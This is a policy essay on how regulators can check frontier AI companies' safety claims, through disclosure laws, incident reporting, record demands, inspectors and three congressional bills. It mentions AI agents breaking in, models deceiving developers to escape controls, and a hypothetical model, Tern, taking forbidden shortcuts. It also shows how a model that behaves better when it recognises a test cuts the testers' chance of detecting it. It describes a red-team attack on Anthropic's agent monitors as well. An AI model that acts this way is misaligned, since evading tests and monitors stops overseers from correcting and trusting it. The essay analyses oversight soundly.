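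A notice is more useful if it explains what the company does with the model. California's SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and the EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for information on how a company has used a model. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what a developer should disclose about internal deployments. They suggest asking whether the internal model belongs to the same family as one the public can use, how long it works without human direction, and what proportion of the changes to the company's training system a human expert reviews. A regulator with the answers would still be relying on the company, but it could decide which internal model to examine first.

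### Reports that companies write

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to release a report with each new frontier model. They must tell the state's emergency services office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

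*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the thinking behind SB 53, which is that California trusts companies to manage their risks and disclose the evidence while government bodies check their claims. The state has made more progress on the first half than the second. The report says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the state would have to discover that a statement was false, and companies do not have to submit the test data behind their summaries.

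A law can therefore require a company to publish a report without creating a power to check it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes one example, OpenAI's proposal for a federal law modelled partly on SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill, SB 315. The developer would write its own safety framework and the report on its models, and would decide what to redact to protect security or trade secrets. An independent auditor would visit every year to check whether the company had followed its own framework, but would not check whether the report was complete.

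Tern's company could pass such an audit easily. If its framework promised virus tests before release, the auditor would find that the company had run them. Nothing would prompt the auditor to ask about a third round of tests that the company had called faulty.

Khan suggests that the law should list what a report must contain, require an unredacted copy for the regulator, and appoint someone to settle disputes over redactions. The regulator could then at least read the redacted passages. These changes would probably not have exposed Tern's third round, because the company had left it out of the report before any redaction.

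### Which incidents must companies report?

The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the deadline. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the California and New York definitions generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, but they cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape its controls. A federal draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, dropped the requirement for harm but also the cases of deception.

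Under the state definitions, Anthropic might not have had to report the break-ins it disclosed in July, since nobody seems to have been hurt. The false murder tip in Philadelphia would be even less likely to require a report. Yet regulators most need to hear about near misses, as the pilots' reports to NASA showed. A definition that covered both deception and harmless break-ins would be better than either state's.

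Defining which incidents must be reported is hard. Khan points out that Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, and that four years later the government had still not settled which incidents counted. A definition that is too broad could also overwhelm a small agency with trivial reports.

A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident does not push the company to look for incidents. Legislators could require developers to keep transcripts of their models' actions and search them regularly. The law would have to specify how thorough the searches must be, because Anthropic's first search missed the January break-in.

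The White House has asked for faster reports without changing the law. Its Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, warned companies in October that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". One of its leaders, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is building a system to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. But the group discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). President Trump called the accord that AI executives had signed in September "morally binding". Companies may well comply, given what happened to Anthropic in June, but it is unclear what they must report or what penalty they would face for leaving something out.

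### Employees who come forward

An employee can tell an agency that a test exists, which is often all the agency needs to know before it can ask for more. If one of Tern's engineers mentioned the third round of testing, a regulator with the power to demand records would know which ones to request.

SB 53 protects employees from retaliation if they tell the state or federal government about a serious danger. But it covers only staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who learned of the danger might have to rely on general employment law.

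In September a coalition of campaign groups told Senate leaders that "multiple whistleblower accounts" that summer had helped show the need for binding rules (Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026)). Whistleblower protections help, but governments cannot count on employees to use them. At Boeing, none of the employees who knew about the 10-second MCAS test seems to have told the FAA.

### Powers to demand records

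Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and answer questions. If the answers are inadequate, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can conduct its own evaluation and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also restrict a model's sale. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

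A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue could therefore be fined $1.2 billion in the EU, while SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. The EU can also fine companies for incomplete or misleading answers, so Tern's company would take a serious risk if it sent only two rounds of virus tests when the Commission had asked for all of them.

The Commission may soon use these powers for the first time against leading American developers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both had disclosed break-ins by their AI agents.

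An exemption in the AI Act could limit the investigations. It covers research, testing and development that a company does before putting a model on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think it applies to the tests in question. Their argument looks stronger for Anthropic's internal research model than for any model that was already on sale. If the argument succeeds, the Commission could have extensive powers over finished products but very little over the earlier stage, when several of the known accidents happened.

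The United States has no equivalent law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand evidence when it suspects a company of unfair or deceptive practices. In October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) adds that people at other AI companies received similar demands.

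Testimony can reveal what document requests miss. An investigator who does not know about Tern's third round cannot request its records, but can ask an executive under oath whether the company ran any virus tests that it did not report. A false answer would be a crime. Questioning under oath is the closest thing American regulators have to a power to go back to a company and compel further disclosure.

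Still, the FTC's powers are a poor substitute for oversight of AI safety. The agency has to connect its questions to the treatment of consumers, and an unreleased model has no consumers. An investigation also starts from an existing suspicion, so it does not regularly give the government test records in which officials might notice a problem that nobody suspected. Random checks, which GAO once urged the FDA to make on crop data, would come closer to doing so.

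### What can government testers miss?

A government that tests a model itself does not have to trust the company's account of the results. But a model may do poorly either because it lacks an ability or because the testers failed to bring it out, so a test of a dangerous ability shows only the minimum a model can do. If government staff tested Tern without web access, for example, they would repeat the company's two reassuring rounds and might reach the same wrong conclusion.

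Models may also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested, which makes the tests less reliable. Suppose that Tern would take a forbidden shortcut in 2% of tasks. If it cannot tell tests from real work, testers who set it 200 tasks have a 98% chance of seeing at least one shortcut (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). If it recognises 90% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, its rate of shortcuts across all the tests falls to 0.2%, and the testers' chance of seeing one falls to 33% (1 − 0.998²⁰⁰). They would then give Tern a clean report about two times in three, even though its behaviour in real use had not changed.

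Running more tests of the same kind is an inefficient remedy. The testers would need about 2,000 tasks to get back to a 98% chance, and more if the model became better at spotting tests. Realistic tests help, but they are expensive to build, and a government laboratory has few examples of how people inside an AI company use a model.

The company has those examples in its logs. A government that could read the logs would see how Tern behaved during ordinary work, when there were fewer signs of a test. It could also compare them with its own test results. If Tern completed 31 of 40 difficult tasks for the company's engineers but only 12 similar ones for the government, officials would have good reason to ask why. Testing and access to underlying data are therefore much more useful together than separately.

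### Inspectors and outside auditors

Inspectors inside a company could read such logs every day. They would also learn about changes to an internal model that no single notice would capture, and could question the staff who made them.

A small experiment suggests what this might achieve. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents. He found several vulnerabilities new to the company. Anthropic had agreed to the exercise, but a less confident company might have refused.

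In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard and argued that only legislation could require every company to have them. Schiff is a Democratic senator from California, where several of the companies are based.

The Super Intelligence Force has instead told frontier developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. This should be quicker than recruiting government inspectors, but an auditor whom the company selects and pays has a reason to avoid annoying it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objected in September that safety claims about AI still depended entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they had chosen. A public body could remove much of this conflict of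 interest by assigning the auditors and paying them from a fee on developers, but the government would still learn only what the auditors passed on.

Government inspectors may come to sympathise with the people they work beside, or hope for a job with them. They also cannot watch thousands of employees, so a company determined to hide an experiment could probably do so for a while. But hiding it from an inspector who attends meetings and reads the logs takes far more effort, and involves more potential whistleblowers, than leaving a paragraph out of a report.

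### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
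|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who would test models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators |
| Access | Through those organisations | Through those organisations | Evaluators inside the company, before internal or external use |
| Power to block | The government could block a dangerous model | No release without approval | The commerce secretary could block a release |
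| Binding federal safety standards | None | Approval required for each release | Set by the government |
| Status | Revised version of a July bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

The MONITOR Act would give the government the firmest control over releases, because a developer could sell nothing without approval. But the government would base its approval decisions largely on evidence from other organisations. The SAFE AI Act would give officials more knowledge of their own, because they would test models themselves before a company's staff began using them. Tern's company could not avoid that review by keeping Tern in-house.

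The SAFE draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim's team thinks this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would give developers a financial reason to look for problems early.

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. Under it, an outside organisation could examine a company closely but, without binding federal standards, would have less to measure the company against. The July version, H.R. 9925, called for independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

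According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, that version would also have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. It grew out of the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered that act the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance as written because it would override so many state laws. Khan warned that Congress can cancel state laws immediately, whereas CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests meant to replace them. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

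### How close are they to becoming law?

None of these bills is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act only on 3 December (Schiff press release, Targeted News Service). The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline on 19 November and were still asking experts for comments on the text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). This Congress ends in January, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

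Democratic control of Congress from January should help, since most of the sponsors are Democrats, but the president could still veto a bill. Maloy is the only Republican behind the SAFE draft. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the July version of FRONTIER, has not formally joined the revised one, though Trahan says they are still talking.

The SAFE draft would also be slow to take effect. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost as soon as it became law, but most other measures would not begin for 18 months. If the president signed it on February 1, 2027, government evaluators might not be working inside companies until August 2028. Until then, the secretary would have little independent knowledge of which models to halt.

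### Does the government have enough experts?

CAISI would struggle to run any of these schemes with its present resources. It receives $10 million a year from Congress, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has had no permanent director for months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). (The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.)

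Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. The system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. The companies chose what to list, so this is imperfect evidence, but it fits the difference in resources. Transformer also describes CAISI's technical staff as among the best in Washington, so the agency seems to be limited more by the number of its staff than by their ability.

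Thorough audits would cost relatively little. Brundage's group's estimate implies that if five developers each released four models a year, auditing every model thoroughly enough to catch cherry-picked results would cost at least $20 million. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would allow CAISI a total annual budget of $20 million. The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million, which could pay for the audits and substantial research.

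Funding will not immediately get governments the experts they need, because AI companies want to hire the same people. By the time Carnegie published *Trust but Verify* in November, one of its authors had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Khan nevertheless argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The government would need perhaps a few hundred specialists, and hiring them would be much easier than staffing an agency to check thousands of food ingredients.

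### Would secrets leak, and would releases take longer?

A regulator that collected test records from every leading developer would be an attractive target for spies. Publishing too much could also help a competitor, or teach a badly behaved model how its developer monitors it. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing general summaries, giving regulators the sensitive details through secure channels, and briefly delaying some publications.

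Another solution is for inspectors to read records and run tests on the company's own computers, so the government does not need a copy of the model. This protects the weights, although the inspectors' notes would still need protecting.

Delay is a more serious drawback. A model may stay ahead of its rivals for only a few months, and people who could use it to repair software or design medicines go without its benefits while they wait. A fixed deadline limits the harm, but if the developer may go ahead once the deadline passes, as in OpenAI's proposal, an understaffed CAISI could leave many reviews unfinished.

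Reviewers could save time by starting earlier. Evaluators who had followed Tern through its training would have few basic questions left when the company wanted to release it, while an outside laboratory that first received Tern 30 days before release would have to learn everything in that month. An inspector inside the company might therefore delay the release less than an outside tester would, though inspection sounds more intrusive.

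### Would regulation protect the largest companies?

Audits are harder for a start-up to afford than for a large company, which can spread the cost over billions in revenue. Khan compares audits and compulsory evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it becomes a serious competitor. Established companies support some of these rules, which is a reason to read their proposals carefully.

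Legislators usually exempt small firms. The Great American AI Act, for example, would have applied only to developers with gross revenue above $50 million. But a small company with rich investors could build a dangerous model before it had sold anything, and an exemption based on revenue would miss it. It makes more sense to ask for a short notice from every developer whose model is above a certain level of capability, and to have the government pay for testing small companies' models. The notice would take a start-up a few hours to write, and the regulator could use it to decide whether to examine the model more closely.

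### Could officials abuse these powers?

The events of June 2026 support this objection. CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department's export controls took it offline, but Transformer found that the results seemed to have had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a contest among advisers with access to the president. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing, was the contact when Amazon raised concerns about Anthropic's safety, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

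Politics has also affected CAISI directly. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, partly because the administration was hostile to Anthropic. In June it stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had since been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings. Others reply that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen, but more influence would not help the public if nobody outside the White House could see the centre's findings.

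Congress could reduce the danger by establishing CAISI in law, separating the people who test models from those who decide on releases, and requiring written reasons that a company can challenge in court. It would probably have to pass a law anyway before any agency could require approval for new models. Mark and Scher (2025) consider such a system sound policy but conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that existing agencies lack the authority to impose one. They expect companies to argue that restricting a model restricts free speech, but think an approval system with proper procedural safeguards would probably survive that challenge. They worry more about speed, because the procedures that protect companies from arbitrary rules can take longer than developing a new model.

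A power to block releases carries a much greater risk of abuse than a power to inspect records. An official who can stop a release can do serious damage to a company's business, or favour its rival, based on a rumour. One who can only demand test records can waste the company's time and might leak its secrets, but cannot keep its product off the market. Governments could therefore adopt notice requirements, record demands and inspections before they agree on who should have the power to stop a model. If these had been in place last June, the Commerce Department could have checked Amazon's warning against Anthropic's records before acting, and Anthropic could have cited the same records in its defence.
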